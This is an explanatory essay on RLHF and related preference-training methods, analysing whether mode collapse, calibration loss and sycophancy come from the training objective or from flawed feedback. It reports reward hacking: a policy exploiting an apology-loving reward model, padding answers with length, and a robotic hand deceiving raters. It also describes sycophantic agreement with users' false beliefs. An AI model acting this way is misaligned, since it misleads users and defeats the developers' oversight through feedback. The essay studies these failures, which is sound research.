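# Side effects of reward maximization and side effects of flawed feedback: where sycophancy belongs

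## How preference training works and what its side effects are

Preference training fine-tunes a language model on comparisons of its answers. A rater reads two or more answers to the same prompt and marks the best one, and training raises the probability of answers like the ones raters prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known version, and it did much to turn language models into the chat assistants that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

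Preference training can leave a model with less varied answers (mode collapse), confidence that no longer matches its accuracy (lost calibration), and a tendency to agree with users who are wrong (sycophancy). These side effects may not all have the same cause.

### From raw text to rated answers

In pretraining, developers train a language model on an enormous corpus until it predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) well from the tokens before it. The resulting model continues text, which is often different from answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, produced George W. Bush's name, followed by a mention of the governor of Florida, a line about an executive order and a remark on the calendar of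 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through all the later stages of training, gave only Bush's name and his dates in office.

Accurate prediction is also sometimes the wrong goal. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception held by half of all people. Developers want a model to be aware of the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

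The second stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. Most later work follows the pattern of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts for this stage.

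The next step is to collect comparisons. Rating an answer is easier than writing one, and choosing the better of two answers is easier still than scoring them. Zhao (2026) remarks in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still see at once which of two answers is better. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers to a prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so 33,000 prompts gave a great many comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their choices also depended on the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data, and to give priority to truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

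Developers can have another language model compare the answers instead of a person, and can replace much of the human labelling with written rules. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) briefly describes Constitutional AI, in which the model criticizes and revises its own answers against a list of principles. The model's behaviour then depends on how good those principles are.

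### The reward model

Optimization needs a numerical score for any answer, but raters only choose between answers. The reward model learns from their choices to produce that score. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y.

The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an older formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

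P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that raters will pick A about 73 times in 100. With a gap of 3, they would pick A about 95 times in 100, and with equal scores, 50 times in 100.

Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices probable. Each pair adds a loss of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). In the example, the loss is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and about 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a choice that contradicts the current scores changes them more than one that agrees with them.

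Only differences between scores enter the formula. Zhao shows that adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. A high score therefore indicates only that an answer is likely to be preferred to lower-scoring answers to the same prompt, not that it is good in itself. A comparison also leaves out the rater's reasons. Suppose a rater prefers the longer and more cautious of two answers to a medical question. The data contain the preference, but not how much length the rater would have tolerated for the sake of caution. The reward model has to infer that from other pairs, and where there are few such pairs, its scores are guesses.

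### Maximizing the reward

In the last stage, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update.

With no other restraint, the training would go wherever the scores are highest, including towards strange texts that resemble nothing the raters ever saw and that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the base model. "Base model" means, from here on, the model as it was before the training step under discussion; in the InstructGPT pipeline that is the product of supervised fine-tuning. The objective is to maximize

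E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

where π is the model in training, π(y|x) is the probability with which it gives answer y to prompt x, and E is the average over its answers. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) over the answers that π gives. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as π puts more weight on answers that the base model rarely gave. The number β sets the cost of each unit of that distance. Rafailov and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It keeps the model among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety.

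This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side is divided by a constant for each prompt so that the probabilities add up to one. The formula follows from the fact that, at the best π, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective. The reward minus the marginal penalty, r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)), must therefore be the same for every answer to the prompt, and solving that equation for π gives the formula.

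What the formula does is easiest to see with two answers, because the constant cancels when one divides. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this form in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, there with logarithms:

π*(A|x)/π*(B|x) = π_base(A|x)/π_base(B|x) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

The new odds between two answers are the old odds times a factor that depends only on the reward gap and β. Suppose the base model gives B twice as often as A, and A's reward is one unit higher. With that gap fixed, β = 10 gives a factor of about 1.1, so B is still about 1.8 times as likely as A. With β = 1, the factor is about 2.7, and A becomes about 1.4 times as likely as B. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and A becomes about 11,000 times as likely as B.

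A very large β leaves the base model nearly unchanged, while a β close to zero concentrates the model's probability on the highest-reward answers the base model could produce. If the base model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, that probability stays at zero however high the answer's reward.

Nobody can apply this formula directly, because a language model has far too many possible answers to list. Zhao presents it as an idealized calculation that explains the form of the objective. PPO uses samples to approximate the solution.

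β has opposite meanings in different papers. Lambert, Zhao, and Rafailov and colleagues multiply the penalty by β, so a large β keeps the model close to the base model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) multiplies it by 1/β, so its solution contains exp(β · r) and a large β means strong optimization. A β of 10 in that paper is equivalent to a β of 0.1 in the others. Everything below uses the first convention, in which a small β means strong optimization.

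### Other methods with the same core

Direct preference optimization (DPO) seeks the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for that solution to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, so that r(x, y) equals β · log(π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They substituted this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the prompt term cancels, and got a loss that trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

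Best-of-N selection draws N answers from the base model, scores them with the reward model, and returns the top one, without changing the model's weights. Shapira and colleagues show that this also reweights the base model's answers towards high rewards, with N setting the optimization strength. It multiplies an answer's probability by N · U^(N−1), where U is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher. With N = 4 and no ties, an answer with the median reward becomes half as likely and the highest-scoring answer four times as likely.

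Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check of correctness rather than a human rater. The check might run unit tests on a program or compare an answer to an arithmetic problem with the known result. Typically r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The objective can stay the same, and its solution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β).

Developers now combine these methods. Lambert describes the recipe for Tülu 3, which used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, about a million preference pairs, and then a small run with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. Most of the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, used verifiable problems, and preference reward models were added near the end. In 2026, several developers also train multiple specialist models and then have one final model learn from all of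 them. A trait of a finished assistant can therefore come from a stage other than preference training.

### Three side effects

**Mode collapse** occurs when a model gives mostly one or a few of the many good answers available. For example, someone might ask a chat assistant to name a ginger kitten in ten separate conversations and get the same name in nine of them. Each answer is fine on its own, so the fault shows only across repeated requests. Repetition is desirable when a question has one right answer, such as the capital of France. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* lists mode collapse among the documented failure modes of RLHF.

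**Calibration** is the match between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. A language model's confidence can be measured in two ways. Token confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer as it generates it. Stated confidence is what the model expresses in words or numbers, such as "I'm 90% sure". The two can differ for the same answer.

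The common measure is the expected calibration error. One sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. Here is a made-up case with 100 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points | 10 points |
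| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points | 2 points |

The expected calibration error is 12 percentage points. Most of it comes from overconfidence in the top bin. The model was underconfident in the bottom bin, which also adds to the error. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has an error of zero, so a low error does not show that a model knows much.

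**Sycophancy** is endorsing or flattering a user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. For example, a shopper asks whether an 80-euro jacket with 20% off comes to 60 euros. The correct price is 64 euros, but a sycophantic assistant confirms 60. A question can also imply the user's view. If someone asks why all the so-called experts lie about climate change, a sycophantic assistant explains why without challenging the premise that they lie.

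Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy by taking prompts that convey a false belief, rating from 0 to 1 how strongly each answer endorses that belief, and averaging over the model's answers. They distinguish sycophancy from incompetence. If an assistant would get the price of the jacket wrong even without a hint from the shopper, it has made an arithmetic error and agrees with the shopper only by coincidence. Some researchers use the word more broadly to include praise beyond what a piece of work deserves, or emotional validation where no fact is in dispute.

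## What makes a side effect intrinsic to reward maximization

A side effect may appear because the training objective produces it or because the feedback was flawed. Two tests distinguish these explanations. Both are thought experiments, though researchers can sometimes approximate them.

The feedback test is to make the feedback perfect and leave the objective unchanged. Feedback is perfect when the reward reflects exactly what the developers want it to, such as accuracy for a factual question or people's real tastes for a choice between poems. This rules out errors by both the reward model and raters.

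The objective test keeps the feedback, including its flaws, and changes the objective. The model still has to learn from the feedback under the new objective, since otherwise not training it at all would count as a fix for every side effect. A convenient choice is an objective that trains the model to match its raters, so that if 60% of them prefer an answer, the model gives it 60% of the time.

Suppose every rater believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that learns from their votes will say Sydney whether it is trained to match the raters or to maximize reward, and it will say Canberra once someone corrects the votes, so the error is feedback-caused. Now suppose only 60% of the raters believe it. A model that matches its raters says Sydney 60% of the time, while a model under strong reward maximization says it almost always. Correcting the votes still removes the error,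 but its size depended on the objective, so it is jointly caused. An objective-caused effect remains even when the votes are correct. For example, 60% of people might really prefer one of two good poems, and a model under strong reward maximization then recites that poem to everybody.

| Class | Perfect feedback, same objective | Same feedback, objective that matches the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Objective-caused | Effect remains | Effect disappears |
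| Feedback-caused | Effect disappears | Effect remains at full size |
| Jointly caused | Effect disappears | Effect shrinks to the size of the tilt in the ratings |

### The same output from different causes

Suppose the base model recites poems A and B equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60/40 split corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Since the base model's odds are even, the trained model's odds of A over B are exp(0.405/β), or 1.5^(1/β).

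| β | Odds of A over B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.04 | 51% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |

At β = 1 the model matches the raters. At β = 0.1 it recites their favourite about 98% of the time.

If the 60/40 split reflects the raters' real preferences, the feedback has no flaw to correct. The reward maximization objective causes the jump from 60% to 98%.

But suppose the raters always saw poem A first and tend to pick whatever they see first. With the order shuffled, they would split 50/50. The corrected reward gap is then zero, and the trained model recites each poem half the time at any β. In this case, the raters' habit and the small β jointly caused the favouritism, because the habit created a modest preference for A and the small β turned it into near-certainty.

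In both cases the model recites A about 98% of the time and the original ratings split 60/40, so we can't identify the cause from the model's behaviour or the ratings. We also need to know how the raters would have voted without the habit, which someone has to find out by shuffling the poems.

A single side effect can also have both causes. If the real taste is 55/45 and the habit adds five points, correcting the ratings lowers A's share at β = 0.1 from 98% to 88%. The objective causes the part of the effect that remains after the correction.

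In that example, the base model had no favourite. Suppose instead that the base model and the raters both favour A by 70 to 30. At β = 1 their odds multiply, and the trained model gives A about 84% of the time, although the reward is exactly right. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that this bias from the base model persists even with an "oracle" reward model, one that fully represents human preferences. Their proof is in effect a mathematical version of the feedback test. They call the extreme form, in which minority preferences vanish, preference collapse.

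Xiao and colleagues also tried the objective test, replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to its own answer. The solution becomes π(y|x) ∝ exp(r(x, y)). The base model no longer appears, so a reward gap of ln 1.5 gives 60/40 again. Unrestricted, the new term would spread probability over every possible string of text, including gibberish, so they applied it only to answers that resemble natural language.

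They then trained two models on the same reward, once with the old objective and once with the new one, and measured the KL divergence between each model's answers and the preferences in the reward model. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so changing the objective removed 29% and 41% of the mismatch. This is good evidence that the objective contributes, but more than half of the mismatch remained, when in theory the new objective should remove all of it. Imperfect training may account for some of the rest.

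### Four kinds of flawed feedback

"Flawed feedback" can refer to slips, shared habits, considered preferences that developers don't share, or errors in the reward model. These flaws behave differently in training.

**Slips** are independent mistakes, such as a click on the wrong button. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists fading attention, time pressure and payment per item among the reasons for rating mistakes. Random slips weaken a preference without reversing it. If 80% of raters prefer A and a random tenth of all votes is flipped, A gets 74% of the votes. An even split stays even, so random slips can't create a bias toward either answer.

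Shared habits push many raters in the same direction, as with the poem they saw first. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because the average settles on the wrong number. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through a hypothetical case in which raters under psychological strain favour soothing answers. If a fifth of the votes come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the soothing answer, an even split becomes 53/47, a reward gap of about 0.12. With β = 0.1, a base model with no preference would end up giving the soothing answer about 77% of the time.

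Shared working conditions also reduce how much developers learn from a large workforce. In another calculation by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between votes within a group, and their votes are as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. If most of the 1,000 leaned the same way, a developer who treated their votes as independent would be far too confident that the lean was real. The numbers are illustrative, and the effect of strain on preference ratings remains a hypothesis.

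Raters' considered preferences can conflict with what developers want, even when the raters have made no mistake. A rater may prefer a gentle answer about a grim diagnosis, know exactly what it leaves out, and choose it again after an hour's thought. Whether that choice counts as flawed feedback depends on whether the developers want full accuracy or want to give people what they ask for. The feedback test can't be applied to such a case until the developers specify their goal, so some disputes about the cause of a side effect are disputes about the goal.

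**Errors of the reward model** are mistakes that no rater made. The reward model can generalize wrongly even from votes that are all correct.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to distinguish these errors from human tastes. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as jargon, vagueness or list formatting. For each feature, they asked people to judge 100 pairs, with three votes per pair, and compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models.

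The reward models contradicted the human majority in only about 15% of pairs on lists, but in more than half of the pairs on jargon and vagueness. In a sample of the reward models' training data, human raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had one. They favoured jargon only slightly, by 54.4% to 45.6%. The preference for lists therefore seems to come from the raters, and most of the preference for jargon from the reward model. A majority of three people is an unreliable standard when opinion is nearly evenly split, so even an excellent reward model would have disagreed with it on some pairs.

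Bharadwaj and colleagues then added artificial comparisons in which the exaggerated answer always loses. Average disagreement across the five features they studied fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. This suggests that developers can fix some reward model errors without new input from raters.

### Reward over-optimization

Reward-model errors matter more as optimization gets stronger. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *reward over-optimization* as the regime in which raising the reward model's score lowers the true reward.

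*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurement. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always labeled the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized a language model against those models, and tracked the gold score of its answers. The labels contained no random or systematic errors, because the gold score counted as the truth.

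The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted simple curves to the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, with a and b as fitted constants:

- Best-of-N selection: gold score = d · (a − b · d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

For best-of-N, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for reward models of all sizes, while b was smaller for larger models. With a larger reward model, the score therefore began to decline only after more optimization.

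Random noise in the reward can't easily explain the decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score is the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, optimizing the proxy partly selects for noise but still raises the gold score. They mainly blame the reward model's errors on answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score length highly. The language model soon writes answers far longer than any in that data, even though the extra length no longer helps.

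An error in the reward can stay hidden until optimization becomes strong. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers of quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The worst answer has the highest reward, but the base model gives it only 2% of the time, against 49% for each of the others. Of the two common answers, the better one has the higher reward, so the reward looks sensible on a typical sample. If the worst answer's reward is 0.1 above that of the best, the worst answer is a ninth as likely as the best at β = 0.1, but six times as likely under the stronger optimization at β = 0.02.

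Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that the average error of the reward on the trained model's answers is at most C · √L. L is the reward model's mean squared error on its own training distribution, and C grows as the trained model's answers move away from that distribution. For example, if a type of answer made up 1% of the reward model's training data and makes up half of the trained model's answers, C is about 5. A typical error (√L) of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could then become an average error of as much as 0.25, though the actual error may be much smaller.

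Recent training runs still show the pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rubrics, which are written checklists for grading answers, instead of a learned reward model. In a medical run, the score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the language model kept exploiting this until training collapsed.

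Dropping the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing it in reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback helps, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which the gains shrank with each round.

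Over-optimization is caused jointly by errors in the reward model and by the optimization. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score fell even though the labels were perfect. It would not have fallen if the smaller reward model had reproduced the gold score exactly, because maximizing one would then have maximized the other. The reward model's errors determined the direction of the damage, and the optimization determined its size. The feedback test therefore requires a perfect reward and not only perfect votes. Gao and colleagues also point out that their setup leaves out a second gap, between the raters' labels and what people want.

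### Three senses of "intrinsic"

People who call a side effect "intrinsic" to RLHF may be making any of three claims.

People who call a side effect intrinsic to reward maximization may mean that it is part of the **optimum of the objective**. For example, at β = 0.1 the optimum gives poem A a 98% share, even though the real preference is 60/40. A better optimizer won't help, because it would only get closer to 98%. Stopping training early reduces the exaggeration but, as Xiao and colleagues note, leaves the biased target in place.

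They may mean that the effect comes from the **learning dynamics**, the way training moves through possible models. Suppose two answers have exactly the same reward. At the optimum, the model keeps the base model's ratio between them. But a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm learns only from the answers it samples. If it samples one answer more often by chance, it may reinforce that answer, sample it even more, and drift towards giving only that one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also attributes a tendency towards narrow, repetitive outputs to the dynamics of long training runs.

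Gao and colleagues found a hint that training dynamics matter for over-optimization too. In their runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings. PPO's limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less over-optimization than the penalty did, and they didn't know why. An effect of the dynamics would persist even with perfect feedback, as an effect of the objective would, but changing the objective might not be enough to remove it, and removing it might require a different algorithm.

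Or they may mean that the effect follows from the **choice of human approval as the target**. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using ratings from people who saw only flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, and the raters mistook this for a grasp. Recording their approval more carefully would not have corrected the mistake.

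Effects of this kind are intrinsic to training on approval but not to maximizing a reward. If a sensor had measured whether the hand really held the object, the same algorithm could have maximized that reward without learning the trick. By both tests, then, the problem lies in the feedback. Shapira and colleagues make a similar distinction for sycophancy. If a verifiable reward favours agreement over accuracy, they say the reward was specified incorrectly, whereas in preference training the bias toward agreement reflects what raters prefer. Sycophancy can therefore be intrinsic to RLHF even though reward maximization alone doesn't cause it.

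### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable and fundamental ones. A problem is tractable if better methods within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. They describe the boundary as soft and several of their classifications as marginal.

Casper and colleagues' distinction between fundamental and tractable problems doesn't match the distinction between problems caused by the objective and problems caused by feedback. They count mode collapse as tractable, even though they attribute it partly to the reinforcement-learning objective, because developers could switch to a version of reinforcement learning that aims for a desired spread of answers and still be doing RLHF. They also count several feedback problems as fundamental. Raters can be misled however well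 they are trained, especially by a model optimized to win their approval. A reward model can also generalize badly from correct labels, because no finite set of comparisons covers every possible answer.

The mismatch arises because their division is based on whether developers can fix a problem without abandoning RLHF, while the two tests are based on which part of the training produces it. These can give different results because an objective may be easy to replace and a human weakness may be impossible to remove.

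Their survey gives sycophancy as an example of three problems. They call the first, models pandering to raters' biases, tractable because developers can select and train raters better. The other two, which they call fundamental, are humans being misled and models gaining influence over the people they talk to. In 2023 they considered it unclear how much sycophancy RLHF causes, since pretrained models are sycophantic too.

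## Mode collapse as a result of the objective

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that a trained model can give the same answer over and over even without poor exploration, a weak algorithm or bad data, the causes people usually suspect. With the settings developers commonly use, the model that scores highest on the training objective gives answers with little variety, and a better algorithm would only come closer to that model. The two-answer formula above comes from the paper's 2025 preprint.

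Their standard for variety is simple. A solution counts as varied if every high-reward answer has a high probability.

### Two consequences of one formula

Taking logarithms turns the two-answer formula into a sum:

log(π*(A)/π*(B)) = log(π_base(A)/π_base(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β

The first term on the right is the base model's leaning, and the second is the contribution of the reward.

If the base model gives A and B equally often, the first term is zero and the odds of A over B are exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 gives odds of e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, so nobody would ever see answer B.

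Such small differences are common in preference data. If 52% of people prefer one poem and 48% the other, the Bradley–Terry formula puts their rewards 0.08 apart. At β = 0.001, that is enough to make the second poem disappear from the model's output, just as it would if everyone had disliked it. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

If A and B have the same reward, as two correct answers do when the reward comes from an automatic check, the second term is zero. β then drops out, and the odds between the two answers stay the same as in the base model. For example, suppose a base model gives a common correct answer 60% of the time, an equally correct rare one 4% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Training with a small β removes the wrong answers and leaves the two correct ones at about 94% and 6%. The common answer is still 15 times as likely as the rare one, and lowering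 β further can't change that ratio.

In this second case, the lopsidedness comes from the base model, and the objective preserves it. The effect still counts as caused by the objective under the definition used here, because it persists under a perfect reward and the objective does nothing to prevent it. But this mechanism should cause little loss of variety during training.

When both the rewards and the base probabilities differ, β decides which answer wins. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with a common answer of reward 0.75 and a rarer answer of reward 1, whose base log-probabilities are −4.05 and −5.95. The two are equally likely at the optimum only if

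β = (1 − 0.75)/(−4.05 + 5.95) ≈ 0.132

At β = 0.15 the common answer is still more likely. At β = 0.10 the better answer is nearly twice as likely as the common one, and at β = 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. The model would give both answers only in a narrow range of β. With thousands of good answers, each with its own reward and base probability, no single β could balance them all.

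Reversing the KL penalty, a popular suggestion, does not make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward. The reversed, or "forward", penalty averages over the base model's answers rather than the trained model's. It has a reputation for covering all the good answers because it becomes very large if the trained model stops producing an answer that the base model produces. GX-Chen and colleagues also derived the solution for this version, in which an answer's probability is proportional to π_base(y)/(Λ − r(y)), with Λ a constant larger than any reward. Differences in reward no longer enter through an exponential, but two answers with equal rewards still keep their base ratio.

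### Non-zero and appreciable probability

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same solution. They infer that a model trained with a KL penalty cannot collapse to a single answer or a small set of them, because an exponential is never zero, so if the base model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too.

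Juneja and colleagues' proof is correct, but it only rules out an answer's probability falling to exactly zero. In the example with a reward difference of 0.1, answer B keeps a probability of about e^(−100), which satisfies the theorem even though B would in practice never be sampled. They also note that the solution concentrates near the highest-reward answers as the penalty weight goes to zero.

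*SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) uses a more practical definition. It defines a model's "empirical support" as the set of correct answers whose probability exceeds a small fixed threshold. An answer below the threshold may be possible in principle, but it won't appear in a realistic number of samples. The paper cites a theorem by Wu and colleagues that standard training with verifiable rewards adds no answers to this set.

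The theorem doesn't follow from the formula alone, because in the example above the rare answer rose from 4% to 6%, which would have crossed a threshold of 5%. The theorem therefore assumes a threshold so low that training runs would hardly ever sample an answer below it, and an algorithm can't reinforce an answer it never samples. This limit comes from finite sampling rather than from the optimum.

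### A task without raters

GX-Chen and colleagues tested their argument on a task where the reward didn't depend on human preferences. They prompted Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to generate either 1 or 2 at random, with equal probability and in a fixed format. A program gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They trained the model with several random seeds and with values of β between 0.001 and 0.03.

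Most runs learned the format and reached a reward close to 1. All but one of the ordinary runs also ended up giving only one of the two numbers. In most of those runs, the number was 1, which the base model already gave more often.

This is strong evidence that mode collapse can occur without flawed human feedback. It is weaker evidence that the objective's optimum explains the collapse. Since 1 and 2 have the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the base model's ratio between them at every β. If the base model gave 1 four times as often as 2, a perfectly trained model would still give 2 in a fifth of its valid answers. The optimal policy would give almost only one of the two numbers if the base model already did, but GX-Chen and colleagues report only which number the base model favored, not by how much.

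The runs that ended on 2 are even harder to explain this way. The optimum never favors the less likely number, however large the base ratio, and it doesn't depend on the random seed. So the learning dynamics must cause at least part of the collapse.

In a simulation in the same paper, where these dynamics are well behaved, GX-Chen and colleagues replaced the language model with a table of probabilities for 100 options and trained it for 3,000 steps. Two correct options with a base ratio of 15 to 1 kept that ratio after training, as the formula predicts, whereas the language model concentrated more on one option than the formula predicts.

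### How a small lead grows

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) offers an explanation of the extra step. It leaves out the KL penalty and analyzes the plain objective of maximizing the average reward, also known as the expected return. To set aside all practical problems, it treats the model as a list of probabilities, one for each outcome, and assumes that training follows the exact gradient without sampling noise.

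Let a(A) be the advantage of outcome A, which is its reward minus the model's current average reward. Sinha and colleagues prove that

rate of change of log(p(A)/p(B)) = p(A) · a(A) − p(B) · a(B)

Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's current probability. An outcome the model gives more often contributes more to the average reward, so it gets a larger update and becomes even more frequent.

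For example, suppose a model gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 20%, and wrong answers 40%. The average reward is 0.6, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.4. The update for A is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the update for B is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. A's lead grows although the two answers are equally good. If training follows this equation until wrong answers make up 5% of the output, A becomes about four times as likely as B, up from twice as likely. At the optimum of the objective with a KL penalty, A would still be only twice as likely.

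After that, the ratio grows more and more slowly, because once nearly all answers are correct, the average reward is close to 1 and the advantages are close to zero. Without a penalty, though, it keeps growing. In a real run, sampling noise can also put either answer ahead at the start, which would explain why some of the 1-or-2 runs settled on 2.

Sinha and colleagues' proof covers only the objective without a KL penalty, so their claim that collapse is inevitable and that their equation holds regardless of any penalty is too strong. Adding a penalty changes the objective. The ratio between equally rewarded answers is then stable at the base model's ratio, and the penalty's gradient pulls it back towards that value. At β = 0.001 this pull is very weak compared with the reward, so in practice the drift towards collapse may outweigh it for as long as anyone trains. Elsewhere in the paper,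 they more carefully describe a pressure towards collapse that the penalty opposes.

Their grid experiment shows the drift. A program moves through a grid to one of two end points with the same reward, and 35 paths lead to the first and 7 to the second. If every path had remained equally likely, a sixth of the visits would have gone to the second end point. Under GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each sampled answer with others to the same prompt, nearly all of them went to the first. The program had found both end points early in training, so poor exploration was not the reason.

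*Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also attributes mode collapse to the training dynamics. It argues that training with verifiable rewards concentrates probability on the answers it reinforces and reduces it elsewhere, until the probability of sampling other valid answers vanishes.

An algorithm that avoided this drift and stayed closer to the optimum would preserve the base model's ratio among answers with equal rewards, but it would still collapse among answers with different rewards.

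### How much variety is lost

Most later papers cite the measurement in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). Kirk and colleagues found that models gave less varied answers after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone, on several measures.

GX-Chen and colleagues ran a newer test, using some of the same measures. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on real user prompts with a learned reward model, then sampled ten answers to each prompt in a test of creative questions. Semantic variety, the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt, fell modestly, from 0.220 to 0.193 with GRPO and to 0.192 with RLOO, a related algorithm. The average number of clearly different answers among the ten fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with GRPO and 3.88 with RLOO, which is within the margin of error. Variety in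 wording rose from 0.413 to 0.497 with GRPO and 0.514 with RLOO.

The change may have been small because the starting model was already a finished chat model, with less variety left to lose than a purely pretrained one. It may also have been small because the formula describes the end point of training, and these runs stopped after three passes through 10,000 prompts. The formula is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size after an ordinary run.

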